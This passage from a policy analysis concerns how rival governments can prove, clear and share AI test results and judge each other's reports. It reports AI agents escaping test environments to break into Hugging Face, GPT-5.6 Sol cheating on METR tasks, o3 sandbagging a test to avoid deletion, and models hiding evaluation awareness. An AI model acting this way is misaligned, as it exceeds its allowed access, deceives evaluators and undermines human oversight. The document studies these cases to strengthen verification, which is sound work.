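These figures aren't directly comparable, because the systems prove different things. By default, FlashProve checks only the one token that follows each stretch of 1,024 tokens. Sable checks a whole reply but leaks a little about the weights with every proof, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model. Results on smaller machines are far more modest. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) proved a model of only 0.27 billion parameters at 57 tokens a minute on an ordinary processor. In *NanoZK* (2026),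 the proof for one component of a small model needed more than 128 GB of memory.

Solberg puts the price of proving 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents. If the work could be split into pieces of that length, proving 73.1 million tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model would cost about $1,100 and take one GPU 19 days. The real cost would be higher, because an agent has to keep rereading a long record of what it has done, and the longest text Solberg proved was 16,384 tokens. Astra is also probably a much larger model. Still, a government could afford several times that amount to support an important claim.

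The proofs' limited scope is a bigger problem for dangerous-capability tests than their cost. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing systems prove only the model's own computation in a single inference. An agent in a cyber test also runs commands and reads the results. If the sender controls the simulated network, it can make the network return error messages until the model gives up, then truthfully prove that the model failed. A proof for The Last Ones would have to cover the 20 simulated machines as well as the model.

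Most systems also prove results for a slightly different model from the one in use. AI chips round numbers in ways that vary with the equipment, and proofs need exact whole numbers, so engineers build a whole-number copy of the model. In Solberg's main test, the copy's top-ranked next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. On two standard benchmarks, the copies of two related models scored within 1.7 points of the originals. The copies seem close enough for a short quiz, but small differences could accumulate over an attack with thousands of steps. If a threshold report relies on such a copy, the two sides should treat the copy as the tested model.

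Methods that need less computation give up some secrecy or certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes one that commits to a model's whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens small parts of it, including some of the weights. Song's design accepts the numbers that real chips produce and checks only a sample of the work. At the default setting, a company could replace just under half of the generated tokens and still pass. Song considers this adequate for catching a company that sells a cheaper model under a better one's name, but a government that wanted to hide a dangerous result would need to alter much less. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a June 2026 survey, still describes industry systems for proving a language model's output as early-stage infrastructure.

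### A third party or joint laboratory

The oldest solution is to give a third party full access to the model and have it tell the rival only whether the model crossed the threshold. Coe and Vaynman say that in principle this avoids the trade-off altogether. In practice, both sides must believe that the third party is impartial and that the other side hasn't infiltrated it. Saddam's government had reason to suspect that its adversaries had infiltrated the weapons inspections in Iraq.

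A third party can use its own judgement, which proofs and sealed hardware can't do. Its staff could read transcripts, notice that the tools were poor and try harder. They could also rerun part of a test and compare the outputs, which takes much less computation than proving them. The comparison has to allow for small differences between runs, and the AViD summary describes a recent prototype that does this.

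Several organisations in the American and British system could do such work, including METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio. The AViD summary says that outside evaluators often have few resources and limited insight into how developers build their models. Beijing would probably not accept the American and British organisations as neutral. A company or institute from a third country might be more acceptable, but few countries have people with the skills and are also independent of both sides.

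The alternative is a laboratory that the two rivals run together. There seems to be no published plan for a US-Chinese laboratory to test frontier models. The closest precedent that Bucknall and colleagues mention is the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear weapons. A joint laboratory could also begin with work on measurement methods, with no secret models on site.

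A joint laboratory that later took in secret models would be one of the best targets for theft in the world. The two sides could reduce this risk by keeping each model in its own country and sending a small joint team to it, or by giving staff access to the model only through sealed hardware. Either choice would limit what the staff could examine, so the original trade-off between secrecy and scrutiny would return.

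### Facts that no method proves alone

A valid proof about one model does not establish that the sender has no stronger one. The commitment fixes which weights the sender tested, and for a released model the rival can compare that fingerprint with the one on the public service, if the service runs on suitable hardware. The rival cannot make this comparison for internal models. Some groups at the AViD workshop are working on ways to prove how much computing power a training run used. A rival could then ask why a country was reporting only a small model, given the computing power it had declared. This work is at an earlier stage than proofs of a model's outputs.

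The methods will also certify a weak test as readily as a rigorous one. If the two sides agree on a baseline for tools and effort, the signed statement can include a fingerprint of that baseline. The recipient would then know the minimum effort behind the result, but not what the sender's best private methods could achieve.

These methods also cannot detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. A developer could train a version of the model to fail certain tasks and then commit to that version, or a model might hold back without being told to. In both cases, the computation would be correct and the proof valid. Detecting sandbagging requires examining the model's behaviour, which again takes more access than a rival is likely to grant.

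Sealed hardware also requires trust in its maker. A chip's signed statement is only as trustworthy as the company that holds the signing keys, and Beijing and Washington have little reason to trust each other's companies. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. They add that this weakens secrecy, because one faulty machine is enough to leak the model.

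Rivals might get round this by having one side make the machine and the other host it. If Washington wanted to prove something about an American model, the test could run on a Chinese-made machine in an American building, with no connection to the outside. Beijing would have reason to trust the machine's signature on the result, and the model would stay in the building. A malicious chip might hide a few bits in its signature, but far too few to leak terabytes of weights. China would still need a chip powerful enough to run the model, and seals or sensors to show whether the Americans had tampered with the machine.

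The Open Skies Treaty similarly lets the observed country inspect the visiting aircraft before the flight or supply its own.

If the two governments ran a joint pilot on an open-weight model, they could also test these methods in it. One side would commit to its results and produce a signed statement or a proof. The other would audit a sample, then rerun the whole test on its own copy of the weights. Sable already suits such a trial because its leaks don't matter when the weights are public. To find out how well the audit works, the two sides could also agree to let the first secretly falsify some of its results and see whether the second caught it.

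## Getting permission and protecting the exchange

A government that can prove a finding may still have no right to disclose it. The developer supplied the model, another agency may have run part of the test, and an ally may have contributed results. An official should get permission from all of them before meeting the rival, because a disclosure can't be taken back.

### Consent and clearance in the United States

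Officials should start with the developer's testing agreement. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. By late November the centre had become CAISSI, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but its agreements with developers were still voluntary. Terms may differ between companies, so officials have to check whether each model's agreement allows disclosure to a foreign government.

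Federal laboratories often work with companies under cooperative research and development agreements. If a testing agreement takes this form, section 3710a of title 15 of the US Code bars the laboratory from disclosing trade secrets it obtained from the company. The laboratory may also protect results of the joint work from disclosure for up to five years if they would have been trade secrets had the company supplied them. Even a score that CAISI measured itself could therefore be confidential.

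Trade-secret law applies whatever the agreement says. Under section 1839 of title 18, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. An unreleased model's test results could easily qualify. Under section 1905, a federal employee who discloses such information without legal authority commits a crime and faces up to a year in prison and loss of the job. The simplest solution is written consent from the developer that names the recipient and the exact text to be shared.

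Classification is a separate obstacle that the developer's consent doesn't remove. Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if its disclosure could damage national security. Eligible subjects include scientific and technological matters, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, if these relate to national security. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, but Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that CAISI would also test models from three developers in classified environments. If another agency classified part of a result, that agency normally has to approve disclosing that part.

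Nuclear weapons information has stricter rules. The Atomic Energy Act treats data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons as "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it or removed it from that category. Under the usual reading, this applies from the moment the information exists, whoever creates it, so a model's correct answer about weapon design could be Restricted Data. The Act allows the government to share such data with another country only under a formal cooperation agreement. Officials should leave the details of tests of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge out of any exchange with China.

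Whether export controls apply depends on which layer of the finding is shared. The Export Administration Regulations cover technology, meaning information needed to develop, produce or use certain items, and disclosing it to a foreign official can count as an export. A bare verdict would probably not count as technology, but instructions for training a model to write attack software might. Section 734.7 excludes unclassified technology already available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution. A confidential message to Beijing does not make information public, so the exclusion applies only if someone has published the information first.

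Two other provisions could help with an urgent warning. The controls on technology for intrusion software do not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", as long as the information goes to people responsible for fixing the problem or coordinating the repair. China's national computer emergency team would fit that description better than its commerce ministry. Section 740.11 provides a licence exception for some exports by government agencies under authorised programmes with foreign governments. Officials could use it for a planned exchange, though lawyers would have to confirm that the dialogue counts as such a programme.

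### Consent and clearance in China

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers secrets in science and technology as well as defence and diplomacy. It also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but would cause some harm if they leaked. A Chinese official may therefore need permission to discuss a test result that has no classification marking.

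Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval. The permission a Chinese laboratory needs could therefore depend on who is in an American delegation. The laboratory would need this approval to answer a question from the FBI, but might need a different kind to answer one from a Treasury economist. Other provisions restrict exports of "important data", a category that could include test results on national infrastructure.

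China's Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, covers obtaining or illegally providing state secrets, intelligence, and other documents or data "related to national security and interests". That last category is broad enough to worry a Chinese scientist considering an unplanned answer, or an American asking an unplanned question in Beijing. The delegations can reduce this risk by agreeing on the questions in writing before they meet.

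China's 2021 regulations on security vulnerabilities in network products also affect incident notices. They prohibit sharing undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. If a Chinese model found an unknown flaw in an American company's software, the people running the model could tell the company but probably not the US government. The regulations also require makers of network products to report flaws in their products to China's industry ministry within two days, so a warning from Washington to a Chinese manufacturer may soon reach the Chinese state.

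These laws probably leave Chinese delegates with less freedom to improvise than American delegates have. A delegate may refuse to answer because they lack a permit, so a refusal is weak evidence that there is something to hide.

### Why developers may stop cooperating

CAISI depends on developers to give it unreleased models, and they can legally stop. If they did, CAISI could still test released models, but it would first have to get past the safeguards, which can hide most of a model's dangerous abilities, as they do for GPT-6 Astra. Thurnherr adds that an institute without legal powers may not know what information to ask for, and that a worse relationship with companies would make it harder to agree on testing standards.

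Suppose a developer gives the government early access to four models a year, and the government values each early test at 10. Sharing a finding with a rival would be worth 5, but it carries a 10% chance that the developer will withdraw access for two years. Two years of tests are worth 80, so the expected loss is 8 and the disclosure isn't worthwhile. If the developer's consent cuts the chance of withdrawal to 1%, the expected loss falls to 0.8. The expected loss from disclosing without consent could be higher than 8, since other developers would notice.

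Asking developers for consent to each disclosure would give them a veto, which is hard to defend when a model has attacked someone abroad. It would be better for the testing agreement to divide disclosures into classes. A developer could agree in advance to emergency notices with a fixed list of contents, get two working days to object to a threshold report, and keep a veto over scores and transcripts. It would then know, when it handed over a model, the most that could be disclosed without its consent.

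Testers can also hold less information. A NIST project with OpenMined, which makes privacy software, aims to let evaluators run tests while protecting the intellectual property of those who supply models and data. If transcripts never leave the developer's computers, a government can't leak them, but it also can't re-examine them later.

NIST says CAISI's tasks include guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. That may reassure American developers, but Chinese developers have little reason to trust CAISI with secrets. American developers would probably be just as suspicious of Beijing's testers.

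### Reviewing a finding before it leaves

The two governments have published no procedure for handling what they exchange. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what should happen after an alert. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent's speech of 10 November left it unclear whether the channel was working yet. The following procedure is a proposal based on the laws above and ordinary practice with sensitive information.

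1. The office that holds the finding writes the exact text it wants to send and states what the recipient should do with it.
2. Technical staff remove every detail that the recipient doesn't need for that purpose.
3. The developer, and any agency or ally that contributed, gives or refuses consent in writing.
4. Lawyers check classification, trade secrets and export controls, and the Energy Department checks anything nuclear.
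5. A counterintelligence officer reads the text as the rival's analyst would, together with everything the government has already sent.
6. One named official approves, changes or refuses the text.

This review could take weeks, which is acceptable for a quarterly threshold report but too slow during an attack. For emergencies, the reviewers should approve a template in advance, so that a duty officer has to clear only the few facts that fill the blanks.

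Reviewers should also be careful about the AI tools they use, because a ministry that pasted a rival's confidential report into a hosted chatbot would be disclosing it to the company that runs the chatbot. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that, during the company's response to the July attack, hosted models refused to analyse the attack data because their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers, so the data and stolen credentials never left them.

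### Who attends and what they may say

Each delegation should be small and have the same members at each meeting. It needs someone with authority to accept a message, someone who understands evaluations, and an interpreter who knows the technical terms. Ideally, the technical delegate should have seen only the approved text and its background, because someone who has read the transcripts can reveal information by looking surprised at a question. Developers' staff know the most and have commercial interests, so they should usually stay outside the meeting, where the delegation can consult them.

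Leaving companies out altogether would be a mistake. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok quoted, identified the lack of private-sector involvement as a gap in the proposed alert system. A developer will normally learn of an incident before its government does, and only the developer's engineers can stop the model.

Delegates should read approved findings aloud word for word. They should give the same reply, such as "We will answer in writing", to every question outside the agreed list, even when the answer is harmless, because refusing only some questions would reveal which subjects are sensitive. They also shouldn't make promises on the spot. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has set a political limit on the talks by insisting that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident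 channel*).

American intelligence rules distinguish between showing information to a foreign official and letting the official keep a copy. Both sides could adopt this distinction. They can give background orally or show it without leaving a copy, but they should hand over a paper copy, in both languages, of anything the recipient has to act on, because a misheard software version could send defenders looking for the wrong flaw.

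### Marking, logging and allies' information

An American classification marking has no legal force in China, so the two governments need a shared marking that gives a reference number, the date, the permitted readers and use, and an expiry date. They could adapt the Traffic Light Protocol, which cyber security teams around the world use to show how widely a message may be shared. "Red" restricts a message to the individuals who receive it, and "green" lets it circulate within a wider community. Most warnings should not be marked red, because laboratories and network operators have to read them.

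The sender should log the exact text, including anything delegates added orally, along with the approvals and the names of those present. It could also vary the wording of each copy in small, harmless ways, so that it can trace a leaked passage to a particular copy, though not necessarily to the person who leaked it.

The United States needs an ally's separate consent to share information that came from that ally, even in reworded form. Executive Order 13526 presumes that unauthorised disclosure of foreign government information, which includes material a foreign government supplied in confidence, damages national security. A warning can reveal an ally's work without mentioning it. If Chinese officials knew that only UK AISI had tested a certain model, any American verdict on that model would disclose a British finding. The United States should therefore ask the UK government about what China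 could infer from a warning, as well as about its wording.

### Writing an incident notice

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a realistic test of this procedure. Suppose the agents had instead broken into a similar company in China, and on 21 July, the day OpenAI publicly admitted its role, Washington had to decide what to tell Beijing.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives some of the dates. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity, which it connected to Hugging Face the next day. For five days after the disclosure, until OpenAI's admission on 21 July, the public knew that an AI system had attacked the company but not whose it was. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing could have suspected the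 CIA during those five days.

Hugging Face's notice of 16 July shows how much a defender can do without knowing anything about the attacker's capabilities. The company did not know which model had attacked it, but it could still report what the attacker had accessed, say that it had closed the way in, and advise users to replace their access tokens and check recent account activity. It did not know that the attack was an accident, which is the fact a foreign government would most want.

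On 21 July and in later updates, OpenAI (2026) disclosed much more. A notice to Beijing would need only some of it:

| Fact | How it helps the threatened country | What it exposes | Include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents in a company's test carried out the attack, and nobody ordered it | Reduces the risk of retaliation | That isolation failed | Yes |
| When the intrusion began and whether it has stopped | Shows defenders which logs to search | Perhaps how slowly the developer noticed | Yes |
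| Which accounts and services the agents used | Lets owners cancel stolen credentials | Little | Yes, for owners in that country |
| An unknown flaw in a commercial product | Lets users protect themselves | A way to attack others until a fix exists | Tell the maker at once; tell the government when there is a fix or workaround |
| The agents were after test answers | Makes the accident more believable | Something about how the model behaves | Yes, in one sentence |
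| The models' names, and that one was unreleased | Almost nothing | The developer's progress | No |
| How the agents got out of the test environment | Little for network defenders, more for laboratories | The developer's internal defences | Only the general kind of failure |
| Earlier warnings that the developer missed | Little during the emergency | Weak monitoring | Not in the first notice |
| Transcripts of the agents' work | Some extra traces to search for | Capability, methods and internal systems | No; extract the traces |

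The resulting notice could be short:

> Between 11 and 13 July, AI software under test at an American company entered computers belonging to [company] without authorisation. We have found no evidence that any person or government directed it to do so. The American company has stopped the test. The annex lists the accounts and network addresses involved. Please cancel the credentials for those accounts and check your logs from 9 July. We do not yet know everything the software copied. We will write again within 48 hours.

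The US government would have to check each sentence, especially the second, with OpenAI and its own agencies. It should also avoid calling the incident isolated, because an early assurance that nothing else had happened would have been contradicted within a week. On 28 July OpenAI reported that its models had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services during the attack, and for a few more in other evaluations.

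Leaving out the models' abilities makes the notice less useful, because a defender who knows that the intruder can find unknown flaws will search more thoroughly than one who expects a simple password thief. OpenAI similarly said it published early to help defenders understand what models can now do. The notice could therefore add that the software "may have used flaws unknown to the makers", without saying how many it found or how quickly.

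Leaving out missed warnings is harder to justify. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported on 26 August that OpenAI had failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. Beijing might then feel that Washington had misled it in July. Once the developer has fixed the faults, a later report could describe the kind of warning that staff missed. Chinese laboratories could learn from that, and an intruder would gain little.

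### When a company must report and a government must notify

Triolo told VOA that domestic reporting duties would have to come first, because a government can't send a notice about an incident it hasn't heard of. California's frontier AI law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. But most of its definition of these incidents concerns death, injury or catastrophic risk, so the Hugging Face attack might not have qualified. In China, a 2025 regulation gives most network operators four hours to report a serious cyber incident, but it was not written for AI tests, and a laboratory might not realise that its model had caused an incident.

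Even a strict reporting duty would depend on what a company's managers know. OpenAI says that in late May an internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders handling a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant those observations were. A reporting rule should therefore let technical staff raise an alarm directly, without waiting for executives to decide what the evidence means.

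The analysts' proposed thresholds would also have led to different outcomes. Under Triolo's suggested trigger, unauthorised access to internet resources in the other country, Washington would have had to notify Beijing about a similar attack on a Chinese company. Under Chan's higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, it might not have had to. In June another OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. That case too would probably fall below Chan's threshold, although a government would surely want to know that a foreign model had been inside its health service's computers.

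A sensible compromise would be to notify the other government of any known intrusion into its official systems or critical infrastructure, and of intrusions into private systems only when they cause or threaten serious harm. Notices of smaller private intrusions could go directly to the systems' owners, as OpenAI's did. Sisson told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach both countries' leaders, so the channel needs an urgent route that bypasses the ministries.

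Triolo suggested that existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies could provide the technical staff, who would also need a way to receive questions. During the five days before OpenAI admitted its role, a Chinese victim's government could have sent a few traces of the attack and asked whether an American laboratory recognised them. CAISI could then have asked developers to search their logs.

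Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful during periods of tension, but whether it lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Chan told reporters that cooperation might begin with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. A notice like the one above would fit that description. Handling a few such notices properly would be a reasonable test before either side sent anything more revealing.

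### How an exchange can fail

Delegations can collect intelligence without breaking the rules. They can ask for one more decimal place, compare the answers of two experts, or notice which engineer the others turn to for help. CAISI's tasks include coordinating with the intelligence community, and Washington should not assume that Beijing separates evaluation from intelligence work more strictly. Delegates should bring clean devices, avoid private meetings and report later approaches from people they met. These precautions reduce this collection but won't end it, so the sender should approve only what it would accept the rival's intelligence services reading.

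A ministry may also pass a finding to its own industry. A warning about a failed safeguard is meant to be passed on this way, but a score or an elicitation method could give a competitor a commercial advantage. The marking should state which companies may see the finding and for what purpose, though the sender can enforce this only by withholding later findings. A leak to the press could be worse for the developer, because customers and investors would also read it. Developers should therefore help their government plan its response to a leak, since a hurried denial could confirm the story.

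Disclosures that are harmless individually can reveal sensitive information when combined. Information about the Hugging Face incident came out in the company's notice on 16 July, OpenAI's statement five days later and several updates. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a conference presentation on 5 August, then a 37-page technical report and a 91-page independent analysis on 26 August. OpenAI called the unreleased model "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol in July, then described it as comparable to Sol in scale in August. A foreign analyst could infer from these two statements that OpenAI had found a way to improve its models without making them much larger.

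In the United States, Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something sensitive that none reveals alone. China's revised secrecy law likewise requires government bodies to protect data that becomes a state secret when combined. The counterintelligence officer's review should therefore cover public statements as well as the messages in the log.

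One side may also give much more than it receives. Counting messages won't reveal this, because ten definitions are worth less than one score for an unreleased model. Each side should compare what it has sent and received by layer and by domain, and withhold its next sensitive item until the other side has matched the last one. Urgent warnings should be exempt. If Washington learns that a model is running out of control on a Chinese hospital's computers, it should tell Beijing even if Beijing has never reported anything, because delay could kill people and make the accident look deliberate.

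The two governments should decide in advance when sharing stops and who can stop it. For example, a leak of a developer's secrets might suspend the sharing of scores for six months, while the sharing of definitions continues. Political disputes can interrupt all sharing at once. China and the United States have a 1998 agreement on preventing accidents at sea and in the air, but its meetings stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and did not resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, as Lim and Kok note. The incident channel should have its own staff and a regular test message, separate from the wider dialogue, so that it keeps working if the dialogue stops.

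## Judging whether the rival's reports are true

If Beijing tells Washington that a new Chinese model has not crossed the agreed threshold for network attack, American officials have to decide whether to believe it. If the statement is false, Chinese officials may have lied, but they may also have repeated incorrect information from a company or reported a test in which the model deliberately did badly. Only a lie by the officials would justify an accusation.

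### Why a government might misreport

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines why states that could avoid a war by comparing their strength often fail to do so. In one example, two states are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If both are certain of winning, each expects $80 from fighting and won't settle for less, so no division satisfies both. They could correct the mistake by sharing what they know. But looking strong can deter challenges and win concessions, so each state has a reason to exaggerate. A state also has a reason to conceal its strength if disclosure would leave it vulnerable or spoil a first strike.

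Both kinds of motive apply to AI, and to both governments:

| | Washington, usually the leader | Beijing, usually the follower |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons to understate | To avoid provoking sabotage or a faster Chinese programme; to calm voters who want tighter rules | To hide a narrowing gap; to avoid tighter chip controls and more accusations of copying |
| Reasons to overstate | To persuade China that it can't win the race; to show that export controls work; to help American companies sell | To show that export controls have failed; to win prestige and customers; to bargain as an equal |

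Public statements tend to overstate a country's own capabilities. On 8 September 2026 Bessent said that the Chinese copy American models and "can never get ahead of us". The next day, AP reported, the Chinese foreign ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance. Both were also addressing audiences at home. A confidential report has no public audience, so the motives for understating probably matter more there. Boasting can also help cooperation. The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan of Brookings as saying that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks.

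Companies' motives can differ from their government's. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion, and by July, according to CAISI, it was worth about $65 billion. Its managers want investors to see a strong model, even if a ministry would like Washington to see a weak one. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission that American companies compete to build the most capable systems, while China competes to have its systems used as widely as possible. If he is right, a Chinese developer may care more about seeming cheap and good enough than about seeming the most capable.

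The Chinese government may also depend on those companies for its facts. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes mainly represented the country abroad and did not appear set up to test frontier models. Other Chinese bodies, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory, do run tests. An American delegation should still ask who produced a result and whether anyone repeated it.

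### What a bare statement is worth

Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50% chance that a Chinese model has crossed the threshold, and that Beijing would never claim a crossing that hadn't happened. In 100 such situations, the model has crossed in 50. If Beijing would hide a crossing half the time, it falsely reports "not crossed" in 25 of those 50 and truthfully reports it in the 50 where the model hasn't crossed. After a report of "not crossed", the chance of a crossing is therefore 25 in 75, or 33%. If Beijing would hide a crossing nine times in ten, the chance is 45 in 95, or 47%, so the report barely changes Washington's estimate.

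In the earlier case, hardening the government's networks was worthwhile if the chance of a crossing was above 30%. If the government starts from even odds, a report of "not crossed" would change its decision only if the sender would hide a crossing less than about 43% of the time.

The theory gives little reason to expect lying to be rare. Fearon considers a state that loses nothing by announcing how willing it is to fight. If its opponent demanded less after a tough announcement, every state would make one, including those that would never fight. The opponent would then have no reason to take such announcements seriously. The same applies to a report of "not crossed" if the sender loses nothing by sending it and it always makes the recipient relax.

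How far one side can believe the other's reports depends on how much their interests diverge. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explains that the sender can reveal everything if both sides want the same thing, but talk conveys nothing useful if one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that between these extremes the sender can still be believed, but only about the range its information falls in.

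For example, suppose a test is scored from 0 to 100, every score is equally likely, and the recipient takes precautions to match the score it expects. The sender wants precautions that suit a score 10 points below the true one, and it dislikes too few as much as too many. It can't credibly report an exact score, because a sender with 60 would say 50 and the recipient would correct for that. But it can credibly say "below 70" or "above 70". The recipient then acts as if the score were 35 or 85, the middle of each range. A sender with 65 wants the response to a 55, which is closer to 35, and a sender with 75 wants the response to a 65, which is closer to 85, so both report the true range.

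With a bias of only 5 points, the sender could credibly use three ranges, divided at about 53 and 87. With a bias of 25 points or more, the recipient would learn nothing. Crawford and Sobel show more generally that a sender can convey more when the two sides' preferences are closer. No negotiator could measure a rival's bias this precisely, but it depends on the subject. The two governments have similar interests in a warning about models that escape from tests, and nearly opposite ones in a comparison of their best cyber scores. The sender's unwillingness to admit a high score also narrows the upper range, so a report of "above 70" is more informative than one of "below 70".

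### When silence is informative

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, an economics paper, contrasts this kind of talk with an approach that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981. They assumed that recipients can check any claim, so a sender can stay silent but can't lie.

Under that assumption, the recipient can infer a result from the sender's silence. Suppose a government's model has scored 20, 40, 60 or 80 on a test, each equally likely, and the government wants it to look as weak as possible. A government with a score of 20 will publish the proof. The remaining scores average 60, so a government with 40 would make its model look stronger by staying silent, and it publishes too. That leaves 60 and 80, which average 70, so a government with 60 also publishes. Only a government with 80 stays silent, so the recipient can conclude from silence that the model got the highest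 score.

The argument fails if nobody can check the claims, because every government can then claim a score of 20. It also fails if a government may have no result to report. If there is an even chance that it has never run the test, the expected score of a silent government is about 57, so governments that scored 60 or 80 can hide among those with nothing to disclose. China's secrecy laws have the same effect.

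If two rivals agreed which tests each would run and by what date, each could learn more from the other's failure to report a result. But they would also need a way to check the results they do receive. The commitments, signed hardware statements and proofs described earlier are attempts to provide one.

### When to believe an admission

People tend to trust a statement that harms the speaker, but the recipient also has to consider what the speaker could gain from being believed. In the example with even odds, Washington could be certain of a crossing if Beijing admitted one, because Beijing was assumed never to invent one. If Beijing still hid half of the real crossings but also invented one in 20% of the cases without a crossing, to impress or deter Washington, then 100 cases would produce 25 true admissions and 10 false ones. An admission would then be true 71% of the time.

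An admission that a model escaped from its test environment is fairly convincing because it embarrasses the laboratory, shows intruders where to look and brings little prestige. OpenAI's description of Astra as a critical cyber risk is harder to judge, because it invites restrictions but also advertises a powerful product.

The timing of an admission also matters, because a government gains much more from claiming after an attack that it was an accident than from admitting such failures months earlier. An admission is weaker evidence of honesty if the facts were about to come out anyway. A careful liar might also admit a small fault to make the denial of a large one more believable.

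### Misleading without lying

In June 2026 METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, published three very different estimates of the task horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a 50% success rate. According to METR (2026), its testers caught the model cheating more often than any public model they had tested with the same tools. In one task the model hid code in its practice submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

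| How METR scored the cheating | Task horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the test can reliably measure |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure would put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. If horizons double every four months, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours amounts to about 18 months of progress, longer than most estimates of the American lead. A government could report whichever figure suited it, and that figure would be accurate under a scoring rule METR tried.

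METR considers none of the three figures robust. It compared them with the long-term trend and with scores OpenAI had shared from other tests, and concluded that the model was probably not far beyond its competitors. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. By informal agreement, OpenAI reviewed the text only for confidential material, and METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. A foreign reader should still ask who could have blocked the publication of an evaluation described as independent.

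A government can also mislead its rival without reporting any false numbers, by repeating a test and sharing only the result it prefers. Suppose a model completes a simulated intrusion 30% of the time, and the government runs a ten-attempt test five times. It has about a 55% chance of getting at least one run with no more than one success, and reporting only that run would make the model look less capable than it is.

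Weak elicitation is even easier to arrange, because the sender only has to try less hard. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics without a short prompt that Z.ai recommends, the scores fell by 5–10%, even though the prompt mostly just tells the model how to format its answer. In a test of a long cyberattack, poor tools or a small computing budget could lower the score much more. An honest but inexperienced team might weaken a test in the same ways by mistake.

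### Models that recognise a test

A model with evaluation awareness can recognise that it is being tested and may change its behaviour. If it sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, its government may report the low score in good faith.

O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test. A hidden note said that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out all the correct answers but then submitted answers that earned a failing score, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. The experiment shows that a model can score low on a test it is able to pass, but not how often models hold back in ordinary tests, because the researchers designed the situation to tempt the model.

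O'Brien also cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. The model disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so testers who rely on what a model writes about its situation would miss most cases of awareness. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

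Evaluation awareness may distort tests of behaviour more than tests of ability. A government that reports "no attempts to deceive the testers" may have a well-behaved model or one that noticed the test. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because OpenAI had caught it, and said it might worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults. If a rival reports a perfectly clean result, the recipient should ask how the testers looked for evaluation awareness.

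### A claimed lead and the measured ones

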